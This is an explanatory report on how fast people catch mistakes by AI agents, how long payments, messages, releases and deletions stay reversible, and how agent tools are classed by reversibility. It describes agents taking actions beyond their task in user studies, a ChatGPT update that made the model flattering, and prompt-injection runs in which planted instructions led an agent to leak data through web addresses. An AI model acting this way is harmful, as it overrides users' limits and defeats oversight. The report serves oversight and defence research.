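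In 98 drills covering 12 alarms, every operator responded correctly and in time. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and the time allowed ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. In the tightest case, a low liquid level in part of a compressor system, operators took an average of 7 of the 15 minutes allowed.

An operator's response can fail at most one time in ten to qualify for the usual tenfold credit. A few successful drills do not establish that, because an operator who failed one time in ten would still pass ten drills in a row about a third of the time. It takes 29 straight successes to bring that chance below 5 per cent (0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 0.047). Bridges and Clark also assume that the stress of a real event doubles the error rate, so the failure rate in drills has to be below 5 per cent. Showing that with the same confidence takes 59 drills without a failure.

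The 98 drills pass both tests only if all 12 alarms are treated as one group. No alarm had more than 12 drills, and 12 successes in 12 drills are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. The plants' argument for pooling was that operators responded in much the same way to different alarms.

Bridges gives a sampling plan for a larger unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms, which makes 2,600 operator-alarm pairs. Testing every pair once a year would take each operator about 22 hours. The plan instead tests 131 randomly chosen pairs, which takes each operator about one hour. The unit loses the credit if 8 or more drills fail, or 4 or more if the limit allows for stress. Under the 8-failure limit, a unit with a true failure rate of one in ten would pass only about 4 per cent of the time.

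Since the card names the alarm, these drills measure decision and action but not detection. Staff at the plants suggested using simulators to test detection as well. The drills also cover only foreseen faults, unlike the one the operators at Givaudan faced.

Plants that have not run drills can estimate the failure rate instead. *Evaluating Human Response to an Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* (Stack and Delanoy, 2010) describes a method that the chemical company Dow has used. The method resembles Bridges's calculation, is meant to take 15 minutes and shows whether one tenfold credit is justified.

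A calculation of this kind adds something that a pass or fail in a drill does not, because it shows which part of the response to improve. Bridges and Clark work through the case of an overheating tank of monomer, a raw material for plastics. A control-room operator has to telephone a colleague in the field, who then sprays the tank with water. They start from a failure rate of 0.01 and multiply it by 1.57 because the task is rare, by 6 for stress, by 5 for communication between two people, and by 0.1 because the operator can see whether the spray is working:

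0.01 × 1.57 × 6 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.047.

If the control-room operator could start the spray directly and watch it on video, the result would be about 0.005. Removing the telephone call accounts for a factor of five in that improvement, and adding video accounts for a factor of two.

These multipliers are partly expert judgement, so the result is far too uncertain to justify giving it to two digits. Bridges objects that Dow's method cannot correct for poor working conditions, and he and Clark allow for fatigue raising error rates by as much as 20 times. He also points out that a drill takes about as long as the calculation, which makes the drill the better choice.

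### People supervising AI agents

Experiments on AI agents often give the supervisor unlimited time. At an approval gate, the agent waits for a decision, so a harmful action goes ahead only if the supervisor fails to recognise it as harmful or is willing to accept it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke a limit the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a harmless-looking file it built from the raw invoices. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, and 34 of the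 participants had to approve every action.

Two other studies looked at how people check finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm used records of an agent's web searches to judge whether it had answered questions correctly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal.

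| Experiment | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Median 16 seconds per request | People approved 55% of unsafe requests |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | Median 33 seconds per request | People approved 24% of unsafe requests |
| Yan, approval of every action | About 8 seconds per action | People approved 40% of actions beyond the task |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 230 to 271 seconds on average when people caught an error | 23% to 27% of all judgements were wrong |
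| Dissanayake and colleagues | 10.8 minutes per task when people recognised the defect, 5.8 when they missed it | People left 61% of hidden defects unfixed |

In the first experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The ordinary prompt described only the next action, while the fullest display also showed the user's original limit and how earlier steps had led to the request. With the fullest display, approval of harmless requests also fell, from 92 to 86 per cent. People shown a plain log of the same facts approved 33 per cent of unsafe requests, slightly more than with the fullest display, but the study was too small to establish that the difference was real. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the fullest display.

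Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Other approvals are harder to excuse. Twelve people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

The programmers did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those the person did not see what it meant. They fixed 28 defects. People who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, so confidence was not a reliable guide to whether they had caught it. Programmers took longer when they recognised a defect, but this does not prove that slower work is more careful, because finding a defect also creates the work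 of repairing it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem with a display designed to speed up review. It cut the average time to catch an error from 271 to 230 seconds but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display than with the old one (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

None of these four experiments timed how long a person takes to stop a running agent after it goes wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer. Its 22 participants worked on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance, and either did the task themselves or watched a recording of an agent, which they could pause or abandon. In 10 of 16 tasks, they avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when doing the task themselves, and in two they avoided it less often. When supervising,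 they often stopped at the first unexpected action without noticing the manipulation, and several looked only at what the agent had selected.

Timing an interruption is difficult partly because people disagree about when one is needed. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people applied the same written criteria to the same record of an agent's work and barely agreed on where it needed interrupting. People also sometimes delay on purpose. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting that long is sensible with a stuck robot, but it would leave no time to stop a bank transfer with a time-to-harm of ten seconds.

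### What repeated requests do to attention

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they accumulate. Most experiments last less than an hour, so the best evidence comes from ordinary work over several months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 37 per cent in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22 per cent from people's earliest reviews to their latest.

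The code may have improved, which would justify both changes, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approval of code written by people fell over the same months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found signs of habituation in how reviewers of AI code behaved, but not in their language.

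The same reviewers also took longer to respond. The median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because code waited longer in the queue. A team that relied on these reviews to catch errors in code already in use would have had less time to prevent harm, and its reviewers would have been less careful.

Some people stop reading requests and let the agent proceed automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. Some users did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how common automatic approval is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based partly on interviews with software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it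 may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish.

Showing people fewer approval prompts does not necessarily restore their attention. Yan let one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules and saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided on each action individually. Yan recruited part of the rule-setting group later without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

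A visible failure can bring attention back, though perhaps only briefly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it justifies little beyond further study.

### How far the results carry over to ordinary work

Volunteers know they are being studied, and they learn what to expect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The programmers fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results, and one of them had begun to suspect a trap. First responses are therefore a better guide to everyday supervision than session averages, though even they may be too favourable.

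Real errors are also much rarer than experimental ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, they would refuse about 185 harmless requests for every unsafe one they stopped, with either the ordinary prompt or the fullest display. Few workplaces would tolerate that, so supervisors would probably become more lenient and miss more unsafe requests. But real stakes may make people more careful than they are with fictional invoices.

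With those reservations, all three groups of studies point to the importance of a clear signal. Drivers who hear one usually respond within seconds, and plant operators who received a card naming the alarm carried out the right response every time. Programmers readily recognised faulty code when a test failed visibly. Without a clear signal, many people miss a problem even when they are looking straight at it, as happened with the drivers on the test track and the programmers whose code had hidden defects.

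Repetition affects the groups differently. Drivers get faster with practice, and plants rely on practice to keep operators reliable, but reviewers of agents' work seem to become less careful with repetition. A likely reason is that nearly every signal in a driving experiment or a drill calls for action, while most approval requests are harmless, so reviewers get used to approving them. Response times also differ too much between tasks to apply one group's figures to another.

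The bookkeeper who reads a payment log each evening has a task more like that of the people checking agents than that of the operators, because no alarm marks a wrong payment. The earlier calculation assumed that the bookkeeper overlooks 5 per cent of wrong payments. If the bookkeeper overlooked 40 per cent, as in Yan's group that approved every action, about 44 per cent of wrong payments would get past the evening check with a 24-hour hold. Extending the hold to 27 hours would reduce this share only to about 40 per cent. A wrong payee may be easier to spot than an agent that oversteps its task, but the firm would have to test this by planting some false invoices.

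## How long payments, software releases, messages and deletions can be reversed

The chances of reversing a mistaken payment or e-mail depend on rules set by banks, card networks and software companies. Those rules usually include a deadline, but often it is only a deadline for asking for help. Reversal may become impossible much earlier, when the recipient spends the money or opens the e-mail.

### Card payments

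Card purchases are among the easier payments to reverse. If goods never arrive, the cardholder can ask the card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. *How to sort a problem with a payment*, from the UK guidance service MoneyHelper, gives 120 days for submitting a claim. *Dispute timeframes*, from the payment processor Adyen, lists the same general limit, but up to 540 days for some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as travel bookings.

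The two limits can apply together. Under Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a notice from the COVID-19 pandemic, a customer of an insolvent seller had 120 days from the expected delivery date to complain, but no more than 540 days from the payment. Someone who paid 500 days before an event would therefore have had 40 days after it, which is enough time even for a supervisor who checks once a week.

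A chargeback needs a valid reason, however, and it is unclear whether an agent's mistake is one. Suppose an agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10, and the seller delivers all 100. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), an article by Chargeflow, which sells dispute services, says that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does. But the article also says that the seller normally bears the loss in a dispute over quantity, unless the seller can show that the order matched the buyer's recorded instructions. Visa has not explained how card issuers should weigh the new rule in such a case.

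Other card companies treat agents differently. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes a plan to protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, if the agent has sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public processing rules. A customer might therefore be able to get a refund for the 90 unwanted chairs with one card but not with another.

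Consumers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery and return the goods. A business buyer has no such right unless the seller grants it. A successful chargeback refunds the buyer, but the seller usually loses the sale and pays a fee.

### Bank transfers and settlement finality

Now suppose that the bookkeeper's firm is in the UK and its agent sends £8,000 to the wrong company by bank transfer. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, customers cannot revoke a payment order once their bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. Pay.UK, which runs the Faster Payments system, says in *How Faster Payments work* that the money usually arrives almost immediately but can take up to two hours. It also says that nobody can cancel a payment once it has been sent.

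This is an example of settlement finality, which means that after a certain point a transfer is unconditional and the sender cannot withdraw it, even if one of the parties becomes insolvent. Banks need finality because they use incoming money to make their own payments. In June 1974, German authorities closed the bank Herstatt after its trading partners had paid it in Deutschmarks but before they had received their dollars. If banks could also recall completed payments, one bank's failure could undo many transfers that others had already relied on.

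Even when a transfer is final, the recipient may not be entitled to keep the money. Someone who receives £8,000 by mistake usually has a legal duty to repay it, which they do by making a second payment.

If a customer gives the wrong account number, the bank is not liable for the mistake, but *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require it to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The recipient's bank must cooperate. If the banks cannot recover the money, the customer can request in writing the information needed to claim repayment from the recipient directly.

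Nationwide's *I've paid the wrong account* gives a typical timetable. The UK building society contacts the recipient's bank within 2 working days, and that bank has 18 working days to respond. The process can take four weeks, which would cost the paying firm about £31 in interest at 5 per cent a year.

Griffin's *Credit Payment Recovery*, a UK bank's guide to the same process, covers mistaken payments from the last 36 months but does not guarantee recovery. If a fraudster empties the receiving account within an hour, the firm can still apply three years later, but the account will have no money to return. The process also excludes payments under £25, so if an agent sent the same £8,000 to strangers in 400 payments of £20, the firm would have to pursue each recipient itself.

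Customers have far stronger rights if they did not authorise the payment. Under the regulations as made in 2017, they have up to 13 months to report it, though they must do so without undue delay once they know about it. The bank must normally refund them by the end of the business day after it learns of the unauthorised payment. But a payment counts as authorised if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. A firm that has told its agent to pay all incoming invoices has arguably consented to the wrong payment too.

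If the firm sets a future payment date, it has longer to cancel, until the end of the business day before that date. If the agent dates every payment three business days ahead, the evening check comes in time even for a payment ordered at 18:05 on Monday, just after the bookkeeper has closed the log. The bookkeeper sees it at 18:00 on Tuesday and has until the end of Wednesday to cancel Thursday's transfer. Larger firms can agree with their bank that this rule does not apply, so their contracts are worth checking.

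### When a UK bank may delay a payment

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have also been able to hold some payments themselves. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after it receives the order. It may then delay the payment until the end of the fourth. The government describes this as a delay of up to 72 hours, presumably because banks already had until the end of the first business day to deliver the money.

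An agent's honest mistake does not meet these conditions. If the agent misreads a genuine invoice and pays the wrong supplier, there is no dishonesty for the bank to suspect. If a criminal deceives the agent with a false invoice, the bank may hold the payment, as long as it becomes suspicious before the money leaves. For an instant payment, the bank's software usually has to flag the fraud within seconds.

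The regulator wants banks to delay as few legitimate payments as possible. An unusual payment is only a reason to inquire further, and a bank must send the money as soon as it establishes that it should. A bank that delays a payment must reimburse any interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a supplier's late fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The power to delay payments does not apply to card payments that the seller initiates.

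Once the bank holds a payment, a slow supervisor can be useful again. The bank has to notify the payer of the delay by the end of the next business day, and somebody who reads messages once a day can usually reply before the hold expires. This works only if the bank's message reaches a person, because an agent that ordered the payment and also answers the firm's e-mail may confirm its own mistake.

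The UK rules on payments by agents may soon change. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, published on 14 July 2026, the UK government accepts that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may not fully suit such payments. It asks in Question 15 whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The question does not mention revocation, but a change to the meaning of consent could matter more to a slow supervisor than a change to the revocation rules. If a payment outside the agent's instructions counted as unauthorised, the firm could have up to 13 months to report it and get a refund, whereas it now has only seconds to stop it.

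On 2 December 2026, the defence and security think tank RUSI published *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary that asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying and argues that regulation has not caught up. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for agents in November. Its main concern, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale.

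### Blockchain transfers and the DAO theft

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no bank in charge. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender can't ask anyone to reverse it. People who receive bitcoin often wait about an hour for six confirmations, because a very recent transfer could still drop out of the ledger, but the sender has no right to cancel during that hour. Some digital tokens do have an administrator. For example, the companies that issue the largest dollar-linked tokens can freeze them at a particular address.

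The best-known reversal on a blockchain followed the 2016 theft from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Investors could leave the fund by moving their share into a new one, and the program sent their money before updating their balance. On 17 June an attacker used a second program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the update took place. The attacker repeated this many times and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, which was nearly a third of the fund and then worth roughly $50 million.

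People noticed within hours, but the ledger recorded the transfers as valid. A rule in the DAO's code gave them time. Money that left through a split had to stay in the new fund for 27 days so that other investors could join the split, and after that the attacker would have had to go through the new fund's voting procedure to take it out. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

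Nearly all the response time was spent deciding what to do. The first plan was for the network to block transactions involving the fund, but researchers found that this would make Ethereum easy to attack. Many users also objected to any intervention because they had chosen a system whose results nobody could rewrite. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network switched to software that moved the ether to a new program from which investors could withdraw it. Those who refused kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

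This recovery needed both the holding period and the agreement of most of the network. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code on which hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Nobody could spend the ether, so recovering it was not urgent. But a proposal to release it through another software change did not win enough support, and it stayed locked. A firm whose agent sends €8,000 to the wrong address cannot expect the network to reverse the payment.

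The government's consultation gives the example of a program that would pay a supplier as soon as somebody signs for the goods, without waiting for an invoice. This would help suppliers who are now paid late. But unless the firm builds in a delay, it would also remove the days before payment in which staff might discover that the wrong goods were delivered.

### Software releases

Developers usually keep the previous version of a program, so they can reinstall it within minutes if a new release fails. Reinstalling it does not necessarily undo what the new release did. CrowdStrike's customers still had crashed machines after the company withdrew the file responsible, and Knight Capital's staff made matters worse by going back to an older version.

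Changes to a database's structure, called migrations, are harder to reverse. If a migration adds an empty column to a table, deleting the column restores the earlier state. But if it deletes a column of delivery instructions, adding the column back does not recover the instructions.

Suppose an agent deletes the column of delivery instructions at 10:00 and the supervisor finds out at 18:20. The firm can restore the whole database from backup as it was at 09:59, but it would lose everything entered since then, which is more than 330 orders for a shop that takes 40 an hour. A better method is to restore the backup as a separate copy and transfer only the deleted column to the live database. This keeps the new orders, but they still have no delivery instructions because customers had nowhere to enter them. If the supervisor checked only once a week, as many as 6,700 orders could need repair,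 about 20 times as many, even with the same backup.

Whether a deletion can be reversed also depends on the database. Databases group changes into transactions, which become permanent only when the program commits them. In PostgreSQL, a program can delete a table inside a transaction and still cancel the deletion before the commit. In MySQL, the same command commits immediately. An agent that checked its work before committing could therefore cancel a mistaken deletion in PostgreSQL but not in MySQL.

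Code becomes hard to recall once other people have copied it. The npm registry distributes packages of JavaScript code that other programs use as components. Its policy lets a publisher remove a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Removing a package from the registry does not delete it from computers that have already downloaded it.

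These restrictions exist partly because removing a package can also cause harm. In March 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package that added spaces or other characters to the start of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, directly or through other packages, and many could no longer be built. npm restored it within hours. Publishers who find a bug today normally release a corrected version and leave the old one in place. This is enough for many faults, but not for a package that contains a password or a customer's data.

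A company can fully withdraw an AI model only while the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on the company's own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and withdrew it from its servers a few days later, although it could not undo the conversations people had already had. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had downloaded the files could keep using and sharing them.

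### Messages and disclosures

Gmail holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, so cancelling in that time prevents the error completely. Other services deliver the message first and try to remove it later. Apple's Messages app allows two minutes for this, and WhatsApp allows about two days. Outlook's recall feature works only if sender and recipient have mailboxes in the same organisation.

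WhatsApp's two-day limit for deleting a sent message would be long enough for a supervisor who checks daily, but recipients usually read their messages much sooner. Deleting a message after that removes it from the screen, but the reader still remembers it and may have copied or forwarded it. Sending a confidential message can therefore be reversed only until somebody reads it, even if the app still allows deletion.

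The more people a message is sent to, the less likely a supervisor is to delete it before anyone reads it. Suppose each recipient has a 10 per cent chance of reading a message within ten minutes, independently of the others. If the agent sent it to one person and a supervisor deletes it after ten minutes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the person has not read it. If the agent sent it to 40 people, the chance that none of them has read it is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5 per cent.

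Whether a message can be repaired also depends on its content. If the agent announces the wrong time for a meeting next week, a second message the next day can correct it. A correction can't repair the disclosure of the salary list, because the list was accurate. The firm can ask the recipient to delete the list and can apologise to its staff. If the disclosure puts people's rights at risk, a firm in the UK or the EU must also report it to the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The firm can therefore meet the legal deadline long after the harm has occurred.

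### Deletions and access changes

Many services delay permanent deletion. Google Drive keeps deleted files in its bin for 30 days, and Microsoft's SharePoint keeps them for 93. Amazon's key management service waits between 7 and 30 days before it destroys an encryption key, because all data encrypted with that key becomes unreadable without it. During these periods a supervisor can restore the file or cancel the key's deletion, usually with little effort.

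Whether a deleted file can be recovered depends more on the storage settings than on the delete command. In Amazon's S3 storage service, deleting a file is permanent by default. If the customer has switched on versioning, the same command only hides the file, and the old version stays until somebody deletes that version or an expiry rule removes it. An agent with permission to delete old versions or empty a recycle bin can end the recovery period early.

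Backups help only if they survive the error and somebody can restore them. When a customer deletes a database in Amazon's relational database service, the automated backups are deleted too unless the customer has chosen to keep them. Code Spaces, which stored other firms' source code, kept backups under the same controls as its data. In June 2014 an attacker got into its Amazon account and deleted most of the data and backups in about 12 hours, and the company closed.

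Backups can also fail unnoticed. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, another company that hosts source code, was trying to repair a copy of its database and started deleting files on the wrong server. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes were left. GitLab then found that its regular backups had not been working. It recovered because somebody had happened to take a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier. Restoring the snapshot took most of a day, and GitLab permanently lost changes made in those six hours, including some 5,000 comments.

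The retention period also has to be longer than the time the supervisor takes to notice a deletion. If a firm keeps daily backups for 14 days and the supervisor notices the deletion on day 20, every remaining backup dates from after the deletion. But longer retention has a drawback when people have a legal right to have their data erased, because somebody could leak the data from any of the extra copies.

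An administrator can reverse a change to someone's access permissions in seconds. An employee who was locked out of a folder loses only the work they could not do in the meantime, but withdrawing access from someone who should never have had it does not retrieve any files that person has copied.

Leaked credentials leave the least time to respond. If an agent publishes an access key in a public code repository, automated programs may find and use it within minutes. The owner has to revoke the key, because the repository's history and other people's copies still contain it after the file is deleted. Revoking it prevents further use but does not reverse purchases or retrieve stolen data. Some companies scan for their own keys and revoke them automatically, and a key that expires after an hour limits how long a thief can use it.

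### Who would be in time

The table compares three supervisors, who check every hour, every day or every week. As in the first example, each needs another hour and a half to read, decide and act, so their responses can take up to 2.5, 25.5 and 169.5 hours. The table assumes that they notice the error when they look and, except where noted, that the loss in the meantime is tolerable.

| Action | Time-to-harm | Recovery window | Hourly check | Daily check | Weekly check |
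|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay by card for goods that never arrive | Immediate | Usually 120 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Pay by card for the wrong goods, with no returns and no cover for agent errors | Immediate | None | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Send an instant transfer to an honest supplier | Seconds | As long as the supplier can repay | In time | In time | In time |
| Send an instant transfer to a fraudster who empties the account in an hour | Seconds | One hour | Too late | Too late | Too late |
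| Order a bank transfer dated three business days ahead | About three business days | Until the end of the business day before | In time | In time | Too late |
| Send bitcoin to a stranger | Minutes | None unless the recipient agrees | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Release code with a minor display fault | Minutes | As long as the old version still works | In time | In time | In time |
| Release code that stops customers from paying | Minutes | The same, but sales are lost meanwhile | In time if the shop can bear 2.5 hours without sales | Probably too late | Too late |
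| Delete a database column, with backups kept for 14 days | When somebody needs the data | 14 days | In time | In time | Only if staff can repair a week of entries |
| Delete a database column, with no backup | When somebody needs the data | None after the commit | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Put a faulty AI model on the firm's own servers | First harmful use | As long as the firm keeps the old model | In time | In time | In time |
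| Publish the weights of a dangerous AI model | First harmful use | None after the first download | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| E-mail the wrong time for a meeting in two weeks | Two weeks | Until people set out for the meeting | In time | In time | In time |
| E-mail the salary list to a customer | When the customer reads it | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Schedule an encryption key for deletion in 7 days | 7 days or more | 7 days | In time | In time | Too late by 1.5 hours |
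| Schedule an encryption key for deletion in 30 days | 30 days or more | 30 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Publish an access key in a public repository | Minutes | None for what a thief has already done | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Checking more often changes the answer in only 4 of the 17 rows. I chose the examples for contrast, so that proportion is not an estimate of how often more frequent checking would matter in a real office.

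## Tests of whether AI agents' actions can be undone

A recovery window is useful only if the action can be undone. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, studied this problem years before AI agents handled payments. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots both to do a task and to return to where they started. Before each move, the program estimated whether the robot could still get back, and it blocked the move if the estimate was too low. In one task, the robot eventually did as well as under ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent according to how many situations its actions had put out of reach, so breaking a hundred vases brought a larger penalty than breaking one. When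 they compared the present with the starting state, an agent in a toy restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it was irreversible. When they instead compared the present with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, it left the dish alone. They tested this only in small grid worlds, where a program can work out which states lead to which.

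### Five classes of action

An office agent uses tools written by many companies and can't practise restoring a customer's inbox to its starting state. Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling each tool in advance instead. Their scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five levels, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
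| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, passwords and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or the destruction of unique data | Never act alone |

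If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. A tool the software does not recognise goes into R4 unless its maker has supplied labels that the firm trusts.

The definition of R1 matters most here because "act, then notify someone" is slow supervision. Exact restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent must also already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

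An action can stop meeting the last requirement while the supervisor is away. Suppose an agent puts the wrong price on a firm's website. The agent has the old page and permission to republish it, so the change is restorable until a customer sees the price, which may take a minute. A label assigned before the action cannot record when that happens.

The requirement about authority is stricter than a human supervisor needs. If the bookkeeper can restore a file from a backup in five minutes but the agent cannot reach the backup, the action belongs in R3, along with damage that would take months to repair. Grouping these two cases is reasonable when deciding what an agent may do alone, but they are completely different when deciding whether a daily check is enough.

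### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something (R1 to R4), 57 per cent are in R4, the least reversible class. The share of real tool calls that are irreversible may be quite different, since an agent can call a search tool hundreds of times for every deletion.

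AI helped draft the registry, and its only review was limited. Sufi looked at 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 put the tool in a less reversible class than the registry did and six put it in a more reversible one.

A match rate of one half understates agreement across the registry, because the sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where most ratings differed. In both R0 and R4, at least 28 of 34 ratings matched. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives an agreement rate of about 74 per cent.

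But the review confirmed only one of the 31 tools that the registry had labelled restorable. It moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible. Under the registry's labels, an agent could use all 31 tools and report afterwards. Under the review's, it would need approval, or at least an agreed budget, for 30 of them. Many of the differences were about whether an outsider might see the change and who could restore it, which depend on the firm as much as on the tool. Neither set of ratings is an independent standard, so the comparison cannot show which is right.

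MCP also has built-in labels. A tool's maker can label it as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching an "open world" of outside parties. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and could compare them with the registry's classifications for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The built-in labels were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33, including ten tools that makers had labeled read-only but that are listed as irreversible in the registry.

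Much of this disagreement comes from the translation, which puts every open-world tool in R4 unless the tool only reads. That rule alone accounts for 81 of the 118 differences. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the open-world mark concerns where a tool reaches and what its output might bring back, and "external" can mean outside the company's network or merely outside one computer. The mark was not designed to show whether an action can be undone. The built-in labels also cannot express compensation, so none of them fits a booking that the agent can cancel for a small fee.

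If agents had to ask for approval before any action in R2 or above, the two sets of labels would differ on 61 tools. Only the registry would require approval for 20 of these, and only the built-in labels would require it for the other 41.

### Replaying old runs

Waghmare and Sufi then used records of 2,158 earlier runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count the calls at which various rules would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, the designers of the original test had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent read. The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace the harm to a particular call in 29 of those.

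Their own rule combines the classes with a session guard. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| When the rule asks for approval | Harmful calls covered, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| For every change | 18 | 1,895 |
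| By class, with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row shows that all 11 extra catches depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the page's address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. Treating the visit as a possible leak is sensible when an agent has just read private messages, but it is an assumption about one channel, and all 11 cases come from the same simulated office chat. They are weak evidence that the classes would catch more harm elsewhere.

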